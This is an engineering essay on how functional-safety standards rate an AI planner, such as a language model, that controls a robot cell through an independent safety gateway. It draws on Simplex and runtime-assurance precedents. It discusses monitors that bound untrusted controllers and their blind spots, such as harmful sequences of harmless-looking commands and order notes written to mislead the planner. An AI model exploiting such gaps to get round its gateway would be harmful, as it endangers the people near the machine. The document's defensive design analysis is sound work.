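# Safety integrity ratings for AI planners that send commands through an independent gateway

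## Integrity ratings, AI planners and command gateways

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with active protective systems, such as the control that stops a press when a hand breaks a light beam. Two international standards cover most industrial uses. IEC 61508 applies to electrical, electronic and programmable protective systems, and the standards for process plants, cars and railways build on it. ISO 13849 applies to the control systems of machines. Each has a scale for how reliably a protective function must work. IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels, from SIL 1 to SIL 4, and ISO 13849 has five performance levels, from PL a to PL e. SIL 4 and PL e are the most demanding.

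Neither standard has rules for software that learns its behaviour from data. According to DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a commentary from the German accident insurers, the software clauses of the current edition contain no specific requirements for artificial intelligence. Two engineers from the insurers' research institute, writing in KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, found no usable information on the subject in IEC 61508 either. (KAN is the German commission that represents occupational safety in standards work.)

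Machine builders still want such software to plan what a machine does next, and one way to allow this is to divide the work between two components. An AI planner proposes commands but has no direct connection to the actuators, the motors and valves that carry commands out. A separate command gateway permits, limits or refuses each proposal before it reaches them. The rating the planner then needs is an open question. One answer is that it needs none, because the gateway provides the protection. Another is that the gateway lowers the planner's rating but leaves it some duties. The strictest answer is that the planner needs the same rating it would need without a gateway, based on the harm its commands could cause.

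One example is a robot cell that people regularly enter to load parts and clear jams. A language model plans the robot's work and sends 60 commands an hour. A safety controller, which is a programmable device made for protective functions, serves as the gateway between the model and the robot's drives.

### What a rating belongs to

In IEC 61508, a safety integrity level (SIL) applies to a safety function, which brings equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, with respect to a specific hazardous event. *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector* (Fowler, 2022) quotes the standard's note that a SIL "is not a property of a system, subsystem, element or component". When manufacturers advertise a "SIL 2 controller", the label means only that the device is potentially capable of supporting safety functions up to SIL 2. The same controller can serve one function at SIL 2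 and another at SIL 1.

Performance levels (PLs) work the same way. In ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2023), the current edition of ISO 13849-1, a PL describes the ability of the safety-related parts of a control system to perform a safety function under foreseeable conditions. Those parts may be separate from the machine's other controls or built into them, but the standard covers only the safety-related parts.

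For the robot cell, one such function might require that, while a person is inside, the arm moves no faster than a set speed and stays out of the zone where the person stands, and that it stops if it breaks either limit. DGUV explains that, under the 2023 edition, the designer has to write down for each function the triggering event, the required reaction, the permitted response time, the operating modes in which the function must be active and how often it will have to act. The rating then applies to the whole chain that performs the function, which here consists of the laser scanner that detects people, the safety controller that compares the arm's movement with the limits, and the circuits in the drives that cut the power.

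The preferred method for rating a chain is to add up the frequencies at which its parts fail dangerously. Suppose the scanner fails dangerously 3 × 10⁻⁷ times an hour, the controller 0.5 × 10⁻⁷ times and the drive circuits 1 × 10⁻⁷ times. The sum is 4.5 × 10⁻⁷ an hour, which falls within PL d. The sum leaves out the planner because it performs no part of the safety function, so it makes no sense to ask what SIL the planner has. An assessor can ask instead whether any safety function relies on the planner, and whether a fault in the planner can impair the parts that perform one.

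A rating also doesn't show whether the safety function is the right one. Fowler distinguishes the risk that remains when every safety function works from the risk added when they fail. The first depends on what the functions do and how well they do it, so making them more reliable doesn't reduce it. For example, a gateway that checks only speed, however reliably, won't stop a slow movement from trapping someone against a wall.

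### The two scales side by side

Both scales use PFH, the average frequency of dangerous failure per hour. IEC 61508 also uses PFD, the average probability that the function fails dangerously when something calls on it.

| PFH (per hour) | SIL | PL | PFD for the same SIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 4 | none | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
| 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3 | e | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
| 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 2 | d | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
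| 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 | c | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1 | b | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | none | a | none |

SIL 1 spans two performance levels (PLs), and SIL 4 has no counterpart in machinery. PL a lies below the SIL scale. IDEC, a maker of industrial controls, describes the PL a band as one dangerous failure in 10,000 to 100,000 hours. A PL d function fails dangerously once every 1 million to 10 million hours on average, or roughly once every 114 to 1,140 years for a machine that never stops.

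The choice between PFD and PFH depends on how often the function has to act. Engineers call each such occasion a demand, for example when a dangerous command reaches the gateway. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a university compendium on IEC 61508, distinguishes three modes. In low-demand mode, demands come less than once a year on average, and PFD applies. In high-demand mode, they come once a year or more, and in continuous mode the function runs as part of normal operation. PFH applies in both of these modes.

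In the mode with rare demands, the frequency of the hazardous event is the demand rate multiplied by the PFD. In Lundteigen's example, a function with a PFD of 5 × 10⁻³ and one demand a year leads to one hazardous event in 200 years. Doubling the demands doubles the hazardous events. In the mode with frequent demands, this multiplication no longer holds, because after the function fails, the next demand arrives before anyone finds the fault. The hazardous event therefore occurs about as often as the function fails. This frequency is the PFH, and further demands hardly change it.

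The demand rate still affects how engineers build such a function. Category 2, one of the standard architectures in ISO 13849, has a single working channel and a second circuit that tests it. Since the 2023 edition, the tests must generally run at least 100 times as often as demands occur, unless the test runs at the moment of the demand and prevents the hazard in time. If one command in a hundred from the planner were dangerous, the gateway would face 0.6 demands an hour from the planner alone, and a Category 2 gateway would have to test itself every minute.

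ISO 13849 excludes low-demand functions and leaves them to IEC 61508. The robot cell is clearly high-demand. Running round the clock, the planner sends 525,600 commands a year, so even one dangerous proposal in about half a million creates one demand a year. People walking into the cell while the arm is moving at full speed create further demands, whatever the planner does.

### Random failure, systematic failure and systematic capability

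The bands in the table describe random hardware failures best. Nobody can predict when a particular relay contact will wear out or a transistor will break down, but over thousands of parts the failures follow a stable rate. Engineers can measure that rate and add a second channel that is unlikely to break down in the same hour.

A systematic failure has a definite cause in the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or the documentation, and only a change to one of these removes it. If a programmer enters a speed limit of 2,500 millimetres per second instead of the specified 250, every copy of the controller has the same fault. A second identical channel does not help, because both channels let the arm move too fast at the same time.

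No failure rate captures this well. Lundteigen notes that PFD and PFH do not take all types of failure into account, and gives that as one reason the standard has levels as well as numbers. A SIL also brings requirements for hardware architecture, software methods, tools and working procedures, which are stricter at SIL 3 than at SIL 1. Nobody can count the design faults that remain, so the standard instead prescribes the kind of work that tends to leave few of them.

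Suppliers report the result of that work to users as a grade that IEC 61508 calls systematic capability, from SC 1 to SC 4. The grade expresses the level of confidence that an element is free enough of systematic faults to serve in a function of the corresponding SIL, provided that the user follows the element's safety manual. Unlike a SIL, it belongs to a component. An engineer who asks for "a SIL 2 controller" usually wants one with SC 2 and a failure rate low enough for the SIL 2 band. If a planner were to have a meaningful rating of its own, the difficult part would be establishing its systematic capability.

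When a language model proposes a dangerous movement, the failure is systematic in the sense of the standard, because only a change to the design can eliminate it. The cause lies in the training data, the instructions or the situation rather than in worn hardware, so replacing the computer would not fix it. The failure is still systematic when the model chooses its words partly at random, as many do, and the same situation may produce the dangerous command on one occasion and not on another.

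ISO/IEC TR 5469 is a technical report on AI and functional safety whose full text is public as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It attributes the difficulty to how such software is developed. Developers of conventional safety software start from a specification and check the code against it at each later step. Machine-learning functions depend less on a specification and more on training data, so developers need more than the usual measures against systematic faults. TR 5469 also describes a statistical method, in which testers establish a confidence interval for the maximum error. This method assumes that the test data resemble what the system will encounter in production.

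Demonstrating these integrity levels statistically takes a long time. If the planner itself had to perform the cell's safety function at PL d, it could issue at most one dangerous command in 60 million (60 commands an hour against 10⁻⁶ failures an hour). Showing this with 95 per cent confidence would take about 180 million consecutive commands with no dangerous ones, or about 340 years of operation in one cell. A simulator would be faster, but the result would depend on how well it matches the cell. This helps explain why designers prefer to assign the rating to something other than the planner.

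### From the planner to the actuators

The planner uses the list of orders and the reported state of the machine to generate a command message. The message names one operation and its parameters, such as moving the gripper to tray 4 at 800 millimetres per second. The planner can reach the robot only through this message. The model has no network path to the drives and no login on the safety controller.

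The gateway first checks that the operation is on its list, that every parameter is present and within range, and that the message is recent. It then compares the command with the state of the cell, using its own laser scanner to detect people and position encoders on the joints to track the arm. It cannot rely on the planner's report that the cell is empty, because the planner may have sent a dangerous command due to a mistake about who is inside. The gateway then passes the command on, limits it (for example, by reducing the speed from 800 to 250 millimetres per second) or refuses it.

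The gateway keeps monitoring while the drives carry out a command, because a movement that was harmless at the start becomes dangerous if somebody steps in two seconds later. If the arm breaks a limit, the gateway brings the cell to its safe state, with the brakes on and the motors unpowered. A heavy arm travels some distance after the brakes close, so the gateway must act early enough to stop it in time. Standing still is a safe state for a robot arm but not for every plant; a chemical reactor, for example, becomes more dangerous if its cooling pump stops.

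TR 5469 covers designs of this kind, which some engineers call safety cages, under the heading of supervision functions. In the simplest version, a conventional safety function calculates the acceptable range of outputs for a given input and limits the AI's output to that range. The report describes two drawbacks. Simple limits can be so tight that the AI ends up imitating the limiter, which makes the AI pointless. A fixed range of outputs is also usually the wrong test for a machine that does not respond to commands at once. For such machines, the report refers to barrier functions, a method from control theory that identifies a set of states the machine will not leave as long as a conventional controller keeps within certain bounds.

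ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2021), a technical report on machine learning in machines, describes a similar arrangement in its comparison of several machines that use AI. On a laser cutting machine, AI works out how to lift finished parts from the sheet, but this does not affect safety because guards keep people away from the table. On a driverless factory truck, AI selects the route and speed. People may be anywhere along the way, and the added risks include higher speeds and sudden changes of direction. To address these risks, a sensor-based system detects people and slows, diverts or stops the truck.

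The robot cell resembles the truck because people enter the area where the machine moves. The 2021 report concludes that ordinary machine risk assessment can deal completely with the risks from AI, as long as the AI acts within limits the manufacturer has set. That is a strong conclusion for a six-page document, and it has a narrow base, because the report excludes both AI designed to act beyond specified limits and safety systems that contain AI. The report gives the truck's route planner no performance level.

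### Proposing to a gateway and advising a person

"The planner only proposes" can describe two different arrangements. In one, the AI recommends an action, and nothing moves unless an operator carries it out. The operator can reject a proposal for reasons that nobody wrote into a rule, such as a colleague's coat hanging over the fence. But the operator can also get tired, or come to trust a system that has been right all week. Fowler notes that a person can form part of a safety-related system under IEC 61508, but the standard does not consider the human side in detail.

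With a gateway, the planner's proposed command takes effect unless a rule blocks it. Commands arrive once a minute all day, and nobody reviews them. Fatigue does not affect the gateway's checks, and engineers can rate them, but the gateway can detect only the problems that its rules and sensors cover. In normal operation it passes nearly every command, so the robot does what the planner proposes.

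In practice, then, the planner runs the machine. IEC 61508 calls the system that does this the equipment under control (EUC) control system. It responds to signals from the process or an operator and generates the outputs that make the equipment operate as desired. The planner fits that description even though its outputs pass through a gateway. Fitting the description does not determine its rating, because IEC 61508 allows control systems without a SIL under certain conditions. The first of the three answers depends on how broadly those conditions apply.

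### The level that the robot cell requires

A machine designer first looks for a standard on the particular type of machine, such as the ISO 10218 series for industrial robots. If one exists, it takes precedence over ISO 13849. Otherwise, the designer can use the risk graph in Annex A of ISO 13849-1, which uses three choices to determine the required performance level (PLr).

The first choice is the severity of the injury. Pilz's *Standards Functional Safety and Risk Assessment*, a reference poster from a maker of safety controls, defines S1 as slight, normally reversible injury and S2 as serious, normally irreversible injury, including death. The cell's arm can crush a hand or a skull, so S2 applies. The second choice is exposure to the hazard. F1 means seldom to quite often, or for short periods, and F2 means frequent to continuous, or for long periods. People enter this cell regularly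 as part of their work, so F2 applies.

The last choice is whether a person can avoid the harm. It is P1 if that is possible under certain conditions and P2 if it is scarcely possible. The 2023 edition bases the choice on five factors. The speed at which the danger arises, the room to get out of its way and how easily a person can perceive it are each enough for P2 if unfavourable. The skill of the users and the complexity of the operation count only in combination with other unfavourable factors. In the example, the arm is slow enough to dodge, there is space to step back, and the movement is easy to see and hear, so the choice is P1. The path S2, F2, P1 leads to PLr d.

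If the cell is rated P2 instead of P1, it needs PL e. *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019) uses the same level in its worked example of a paper-cutting guillotine. P1 has to be true of the cell without the gateway, because the graph measures the risk before the safety function is in place. A designer who justifies P1 by the arm's low speed therefore has to show that something other than the gateway keeps it slow, such as motors that cannot drive it any faster. If the planner can call for full speed from a powerful arm, the cell would be rated P2.

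Annex A also allows the designer to lower the PLr by one level if the hazardous event is improbable. By default, the designer assumes that the event will happen. Any departure from this default must be justified and documented, and DGUV adds that the 2023 edition no longer specifies how to determine the probability. For a cell whose planner is a language model, the justification would need evidence about how often the model proposes something dangerous. The example keeps the default, so the function requires PL d, or SIL 2. This requirement applies to the scanner, the gateway and the drive circuits, and the graph gives no level for the planner.

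### How TR 5469 classifies the planner

TR 5469 comes closer to addressing the planner separately. The joint ISO/IEC subcommittee for AI published the original, *Artificial intelligence* (2024), in January 2024. As a technical report, it provides information but is not binding. A set of technical specifications, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is to follow. According to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, the second part will include guidance on using conventional safety functions to keep a system with AI safe, as in the robot cell. The third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, which gives examples of application, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

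Clause 6 of TR 5469 gives an example classification with two axes. The first is the technology class, which depends on whether developers can show that the AI has the properties that safety requires. For Class I, the existing functional safety standards are enough to show this. Class II also needs additional methods, which developers can identify. For Class III, neither the existing standards nor any known additional methods are enough. A single product can contain components from several classes. The C++ libraries under a neural network may belong to Class I, while deep learning models, which include large language models, are more likely to belong to Class II or III.

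The second axis is the usage level, which describes what the AI does in relation to the safety function.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | in the safety-related system, automated decisions possible | existing standards | additional requirements | no known method |
| A2 | in the safety-related system, no automated decisions (e.g. diagnostics) | existing standards | additional requirements | no known method |
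| B1 | only in development, automated decisions by the resulting function possible | existing standards | additional requirements | no known method |
| B2 | only in development, no automated decisions possible | existing standards | additional requirements | no known method |
| C | outside the safety function, indirect effect on it possible | existing standards | additional requirements | no known method |
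| D | outside the safety function, no effect on it | existing standards | existing standards | existing standards |

In KAN, Steimers and Bömer criticised both axes when the report was still a draft. The usage levels do not reflect the actual risk from the whole system, so a planner that stacks foam blocks gets the same letter as one that swings steel billets. The technology classes depend on compliance with standards rather than on the features of the technology, even though the report was written because those standards did not cover AI. Both criticisms still apply to the published table. The table contains no SIL or PL, so it cannot be used to look up a rating for the planner.

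However, it raises the question of whether the planner belongs to level C or level D. Level D requires that the AI have no impact on the safety function "due to sufficient segregation and behaviour control". The example given is software in a sandbox or under a hypervisor, which isolates it from everything else on the same computer. The example for level C is an AI technique that increases or decreases the demand rate on a safety system.

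The case for D is that the planner cannot reach the gateway's memory, rules or sensors, while the gateway controls the planner's behaviour by limiting what gets through. Also, in high-demand mode, the number of demands hardly changes how often the hazardous event occurs. On this argument, the safety function is exactly as good with a planner that proposes ten dangerous movements a day as with one that proposes none.

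The wording favours C. Every dangerous proposal is a demand on the gateway, and a changed demand rate is the report's own example of an indirect effect. The example requires only that the safety function act more or less often, not that it become any worse. Segregation stops the planner from damaging the gateway, but it doesn't reduce the number of dangerous commands that arrive. To claim D, a designer would have to show that this number doesn't affect the function. It clearly does in a Category 2 gateway, where tests must outnumber demands by a hundred to one.

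At level D, a language model's class does not matter, and the table even permits the model to keep learning in operation. At level C, the model must stop learning before it enters service. If it belongs to Class II, the designer must also draw up requirements beyond those of the existing standards. If it belongs to Class III, TR 5469 offers no method.

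## The view that the gateway carries the rating and the planner needs none

On this view, the planner is production equipment. It decides what the machine makes and in what order, while the gateway, its sensors and the power-cutting circuits protect people. In the robot cell, a designer who takes this view assigns PL d, or SIL 2, to that protective chain and places the planner at usage level D of TR 5469. The planner receives no SIL, PL or systematic capability.

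Process plants have worked this way for decades. An ordinary control system runs a reactor, and a separate protection system shuts the reactor down if the control system fails. Most of what a gateway does is what the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) calls a protective interlock in *Control systems*, its guidance for sites with major hazards. A protective interlock prevents an operator or a control system from taking an action that might start a hazard, whereas a trip acts later, when a measurement has passed a set point.

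The robot cell's gateway acts as an interlock when it refuses a command, and as a trip when it stops an arm that has broken a limit. HSE expects interlocks to reset themselves, but trips should not do so without adequate justification. The planner may therefore send another command straight after a refusal, but it should not be able to restart the arm after a stop.

### The conditions in IEC 61508

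The argument starts with the definition of a safety-related system, because IEC 61508 applies its requirements to such systems. Omron's *What Is A Safety-Related System In The Context Of IEC 61508?* reproduces the IEC's 2005 explanation, which defines a safety-related system as all the hardware, software and people necessary to carry out a safety function. The system can stand alone, like a fire detector, or be part of other equipment, like the speed control in a machine tool. The robot cell's planner is not necessary to the safety function, because the protective chain can still stop the arm when the planner is switched off.

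That is not quite enough, because a control system that fails places demands on the protection. IEC 61508-1 sets four conditions under which such a control system need not be designated as safety-related. Engineers often cite these conditions as clause 7.5.2.4 and the consequence of not meeting them as 7.5.2.5, but those are the clause numbers from the 1998 edition. In the 2010 edition, as Fowler explains, the conditions are in 7.5.2.6, and 7.5.2.5 contains a rule about failure rates.

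The 2010 edition is still in force. Genorma's *IEC 61508-1 ED3* gives 13 November 2026 as the close of voting on the third edition, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* lists early 2027 as the expected publication date. The numbering may then change again.

The IEC's summary of the conditions appears in Omron's *Do Control Systems That Place Demands On A Safety-Related System...* The designer must:

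- allow for a dangerous failure rate of the control system higher than 10⁻⁵ per hour;
- demonstrate adequately that the control system achieves the rate allowed for;
- determine all its reasonably foreseeable dangerous failure modes;
- keep it separate and independent from all safety-related systems.

#### The claimed failure rate

The 10⁻⁵ figure limits how much reliability a designer may claim for a control system that isn't built to the standard. It is not a reliability target. A rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour means one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years of continuous running. Even if such a system fails only once in 50 years, the designer must count it as failing once in 11.

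In an early account from inside HSE, *Determination of Safety Requirements for Safety-Related Protection and Control Systems*, Brown (2000) explained that the limit stops designers from making unrealistic claims for a control system in order to ease the requirement on the protection. In his formula for rare demands, the required PFD is the tolerable frequency of the hazardous event divided by its frequency without protection.

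Suppose a reactor may overheat dangerously no more than once in 10,000 years, and only a control failure can cause this. At 10⁻⁵ failures an hour, the control system fails about 0.088 times a year, so the protection system needs a PFD of about 1.1 × 10⁻³, which is in the SIL 2 band. If the designer could claim 10⁻⁷ failures an hour, the required PFD would be 0.11, which is too weak even for SIL 1. An optimistic figure for the control system would therefore remove the case for a rated protection system.

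For the robot cell, with 60 commands an hour, the best permitted claim is one dangerous command in 6 million. In the strongest form of the unrated design, the designer forgoes that claim and assumes that every command may be dangerous, so the gateway must handle 60 demands an hour. In high-demand mode, the extra demands barely affect how often the hazardous event occurs, but they do affect the hardware. A Category 2 gateway would have to test itself every 0.6 seconds or at each command, so the designer would probably choose two channels instead.

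#### Evidence for the rate

Under the standard, data for the claimed rate can come from operating experience in a similar application, a reliability analysis that follows a recognised procedure, or an industry database on generic equipment. None of these suits a language model well. Databases of relays and valves contain nothing comparable, and a model that is a few months old has little operating history.

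The designer only needs evidence for the rate of dangerous commands that the design assumes. If that rate is 60 an hour, the designer must show that the planner cannot exceed it. The gateway can enforce the limit by discarding any further messages, and an engineer can test this in an afternoon without measuring how often the model makes mistakes. A designer who wants to assume a lower rate, such as one dangerous command a week, needs data about the model, and those data may no longer apply after the supplier updates it.

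#### Foreseeable failure modes

Listing the failure modes looks like a harder condition to meet, because nobody can list all the ways a language model might go wrong internally. Fowler says the analysis must cover normal and abnormal operation, faults, reasonably foreseeable misuse, and malevolent or unauthorised action. For a planner that reads free text, malevolent action includes writing an order note to mislead it.

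Supporters of the unrated design reply that engineers can do the analysis at the planner's output. A command message can name the wrong operation, contain a wrong value, or arrive late, twice, at the wrong moment or not at all. For each operation, an engineer can ask what happens in each of these cases without knowing why the model sent the message.

Relying on the gateway alone works best when it can detect the danger from a single message. A series of harmless-looking movements might leave a heavy part balanced on the edge of a table, and a list of bad messages would not include that outcome. Whether a gateway can recognise such cases is a separate problem. A planner can also cause a hazard by not sending commands, for example in a plant that needs active cooling.

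#### Separation

The designer must also keep the planner separate and independent from the gateway. HSE's guidance allows control and protection to share some things, such as power supplies, wiring routes or maintenance procedures, but the designer must then define how they remain independent and consider failures that could affect both. The robot cell meets the basic requirement because the gateway has its own sensors, but showing that no hidden connection remains takes considerably more work.

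### When a condition fails

If the design cannot meet all four conditions, the control system becomes safety-related. Fowler notes that a control system with a claimed failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour must meet all the requirements for the corresponding SIL. Suppose the designer of the robot cell relies on the planner to keep the arm away from people and claims a failure rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour for that function. That rate is in the SIL 2 band, so the planner must meet the SIL 2 requirements.

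Systematic failures are generally impossible to quantify, so the introduction to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010) lets a designer treat a safety function's target figure as achieved if the design meets all the standard's requirements. Test results alone do not satisfy those requirements, and a developer who trained a model by methods that don't meet them cannot treat the target as achieved on this basis.

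The planned third edition makes rating the planner even less attractive. The 2025 draft in iTeh Standards' *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* adopts the technology classes from TR 5469. It applies to Class I software, and to Class II software together with the additional requirements in ISO/IEC TS 22440. It does not provide for Class III software, although the SIL concept can still apply to the hardware that runs it. If a language model belongs to Class III, a designer who makes it safety-related cannot achieve compliance through the draft.

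Supporters of the unrated design conclude from this that such a model belongs outside the safety function, where the draft does not restrict it. But this only shows that the model would be hard to rate, and a component that is hard to rate can still affect safety. The better argument is that the designer can usually withdraw the claim that the planner performs a safety function. If the gateway takes over keeping the arm away from people, the planner no longer needs credit for it.

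Giving the task to a person would not help much. HSE assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails to act correctly on one demand in ten, or one in a hundred if the alarms and training are designed with exceptional care.

HSE says that control systems that are not safety-related may still contribute to safety, and that their owners should design, operate and maintain them properly. The strictest supporters of this view tend to overlook that qualification. If failures of these systems can raise the demand rate, the designer should have considered how they fail and how often. A planner without a SIL is therefore still subject to ordinary engineering standards.

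### The boundary in ISO 13849

ISO 13849 leads to a similar result because it assigns a PL only to the safety-related parts of the control system. These parts begin where a safety-related signal arises, such as at the laser scanner, and end at the elements that switch the power, such as the main contacts of a contactor. The planner performs no part of the safety function, so it is not one of these parts and receives no PL.

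ISO 13849 differs from IEC 61508 here because it determines which parts need a rating by their function, not by their claimed failure rate. Suppose the designer relies on the planner to slow the arm when someone enters, and claims only that it fails to do so no more than 5 × 10⁻⁵ times an hour. That rate is too high for SIL 1 but falls in the band for PL a. Slowing the arm is now a safety function, and the planner needs a PL because it helps perform it. The planner can stay unrated under ISO 13849 only if the design takes no safety credit for it.

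The boundary also affects how engineers program the gateway. Under ISO 13849-1, they may not combine safety-related signals with other signals in a way that weakens the safety-related ones. A rule that permits full speed if either the scanner or the planner reports an empty cell would break this requirement, because one mistaken report from the planner would override the scanner. A rule that requires both reports would comply. The planner could then make the robot slower than necessary but never faster than the scanner allows.

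### The Simplex argument

The standards permit an unrated controller under certain conditions but do not explain why a simple device should be able to keep a complicated one safe. The best-known explanation is in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a 2001 article by Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois. Developers can verify a simple component thoroughly, while a complex one performs better but will always contain some undiscovered faults. Sha proposed using both and letting the simple component take over whenever the complex one puts the system at risk.

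He illustrated the idea with sorting. A fast but unverified program sorts a list, and a slow, verified program then goes through the result. The slow program has almost nothing to do if the fast one worked, and sorts the list itself if it didn't. The user gets a sorted list either way, and a fault in the fast program only makes the sorting take longer.

Sha's design for a machine, called the Simplex architecture, has three parts. According to *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), a high-performance controller normally runs the machine. A high-assurance controller can keep the machine stable and safe, perhaps with worse performance. A decision module switches to the high-assurance controller when it detects an unsafe action. The paper covers high-performance controllers that use reinforcement learning, which means they learn by trial and reward.

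The decision module needs a precise test, and *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes one based on the machine's state, a list *x* of quantities such as positions and speeds. Engineers first calculate a region of states from which the safety controller can always bring the machine back to rest without exceeding the limits of the actuators. In the common linear case, this region is an ellipsoid, the set of states for which *xᵀPx* is below a fixed value, usually 1. The matrix *P* comes from a model of the machine and its safety controller. The value of *xᵀPx* is zero at the resting point and rises towards the boundary.

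Any controller, however unreliable, may run the machine while the machine's state is inside the ellipsoid. In each cycle, the decision module calculates whether the machine would remain safe if the complex controller ran for one more cycle and the safety controller then took over permanently. If so, the complex controller keeps control.

The same test gives braking distances for the robot arm that don't depend on how good the planner is. Suppose the arm moves at no more than 0.8 metres per second, its brakes slow it by 2 metres per second every second, and the gateway checks it every hundredth of a second. The arm needs 0.16 metres to stop and covers 0.008 metres between checks, so the gateway must brake when the arm is 0.168 metres from a fixed limit. If the limit is a person who may walk towards the arm at 1.6 metres per second, that person covers another 0.656 metres before the arm stops,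 so the gateway must brake at about 0.82 metres, plus an allowance for the scanner's delay.

The argument does depend on the gateway working correctly. The guarantee in *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* holds only if the safety controller and decision module execute correctly in every control cycle. *S3A* (2012) describes a version that runs both on a dedicated chip, separate from the microprocessor that runs the complex controller. It was designed to protect a plant even when malware has infected the complex controller. Assuming malware is stronger than assuming a planner that makes mistakes, but the argument still holds because it doesn't depend on whether the complex controller's bad commands are accidental or malicious.

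*S3A* also mentions the practical advantage that engineers can upgrade the complex controller safely. For an AI planner, this may matter more than the saving on certification, because suppliers replace language models every few months. If the safety case does not refer to the model, engineers need not reopen it for each new version. *S3A* lists earlier uses of Simplex, including remote-controlled cars, pacemakers and advanced avionics. These systems are much better defined than a workshop with people walking through it.

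Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues later removed the need to verify the fallback controller in advance, using checks while the system runs instead, in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021). They proved that the architecture is safe and used it in simulations of groups of F-16 aircraft, with collision-avoidance neural networks that occasionally issue unsafe commands. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) extends the approach to systems with several controllers. Each component gets its own switching rule, based on explicit assumptions about its surroundings, so that the whole system keeps its safety properties.

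These proofs all depend on a correct description of the machine and its surroundings. If the brakes are worn and slow the arm by only 1 metre per second every second, the arm needs 0.32 metres to stop, and a gateway that brakes at 0.168 metres acts too late. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), which uses Simplex for machines controlled by large pretrained models, therefore treats Simplex as a complement to work done before deployment. Testing supplies the observed failure modes and the monitor's thresholds, and verification supplies the safety constraints. This supports leaving the planner unrated, provided it has been tested.

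### Run-time assurance in aviation

Aviation has a published practice based on the same idea, ASTM F3269. The standards body ASTM first issued it in 2017 for unmanned aircraft and broadened it in 2021 to aircraft systems in general. It covers functions too complex to certify by the usual methods. A safety monitor watches the aircraft, and a switch transfers control to a recovery function if the complex function is about to take the aircraft outside safe bounds. Developers concentrate the assurance work on these three components, in proportion to the harm their failure could cause.

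*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) shows that the nature of the complex controller matters little in such designs. It may be a neural network, other complex software or a human pilot. The paper's example is Auto GCAS, which prevents fighter aircraft from hitting the ground. When a collision is imminent, Auto GCAS rolls the aircraft and pulls it up in a predefined manoeuvre, then returns control to the pilot. The pilot has no integrity level, and Auto GCAS does not need the pilot to have one.

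The comparison is limited because pilots train for years and Auto GCAS rarely intervenes, whereas the robot cell's gateway may face a dangerous command at any time. ASTM F3269 also uses aviation's own assurance levels rather than SIL or PL. Still, the standard shows that a safety-conscious industry accepts an architecture in which most of the assurance work goes into the bounding components.

### Automatic trains under ETCS

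On European railways, the two ratings differ widely. The European Train Control System (ETCS) sends each train a movement authority, which states how far it may travel, and the speed limits along the way. An onboard computer calculates how late the train can brake and still stop in time, and applies the brakes if the train goes too fast. A separate function, automatic train operation (ATO), drives the train, accelerating, coasting and stopping at platforms to keep to the timetable.

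Suppliers build the protective core of the European Train Control System (ETCS) to SIL 4. With a driver in the cab, automatic train operation (ATO) normally has no SIL, a level that European railway standards call "basic integrity". London's Thameslink line has carried passengers with this combination since 2018. If ATO calls for full power towards a red signal, ETCS stops the train. ATO reads the limits from ETCS so that it can plan within them, but ETCS calculates when to brake without relying on ATO's plan. An AI planner could likewise use its gateway's limits to propose fewer movements that the gateway has to refuse.

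This is the closest precedent for a command gateway with a high rating and a planner with none, but it covers only the hazards that ETCS can address, mainly excessive speed and travel beyond the movement authority. ETCS cannot detect a person on the track, so the driver still watches the line. If a railway removes the driver, other protective functions have to take over this task, and they need their own ratings. ATO is also conventional software with a narrow task, and ETCS can detect its dangerous outputs from speed and position alone.

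### Data-centre cooling

A 2018 project by Google and its AI company DeepMind is closer in its technology. In 2016, DeepMind's system only recommended settings for the cooling equipment in Google's data centres, and operators decided whether to apply them. In 2018 it began to control the equipment directly. Every five minutes, the AI in the cloud took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted how possible actions would affect energy use, and chose the best ones that met its safety constraints. It then sent them to the data centre, where the local control system checked them against its own constraints before carrying them out.

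The operators wrote the list of constraints that the cloud system checked its actions against. They could exit AI control at any time, and if the AI failed, the local system went back to conventional rules. DeepMind reported average energy savings of about 30 per cent. It had deliberately restricted the AI to a narrower operating range than the equipment allowed, accepting smaller savings as a result.

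The project shows that a learned planner can be useful under a gateway that limits it quite tightly. It gives less support to the view that the planner needs no rating, because DeepMind's account assigned no SIL to either the AI or the local controls, and the main danger was overheated servers rather than injured people. The AI also had several safety duties, including vetting its own actions and discarding those in which it had low confidence, so the design did not rely on the local check alone.

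### Therac-25

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine from Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), shows the danger of removing an independent check. Its predecessor, the Therac-20, had hardware interlocks that prevented the beam from firing in a dangerous configuration, whatever the software did. AECL left these interlocks out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. Between 1985 and 1987, the machine gave at least six patients massive overdoses, and several of them died.

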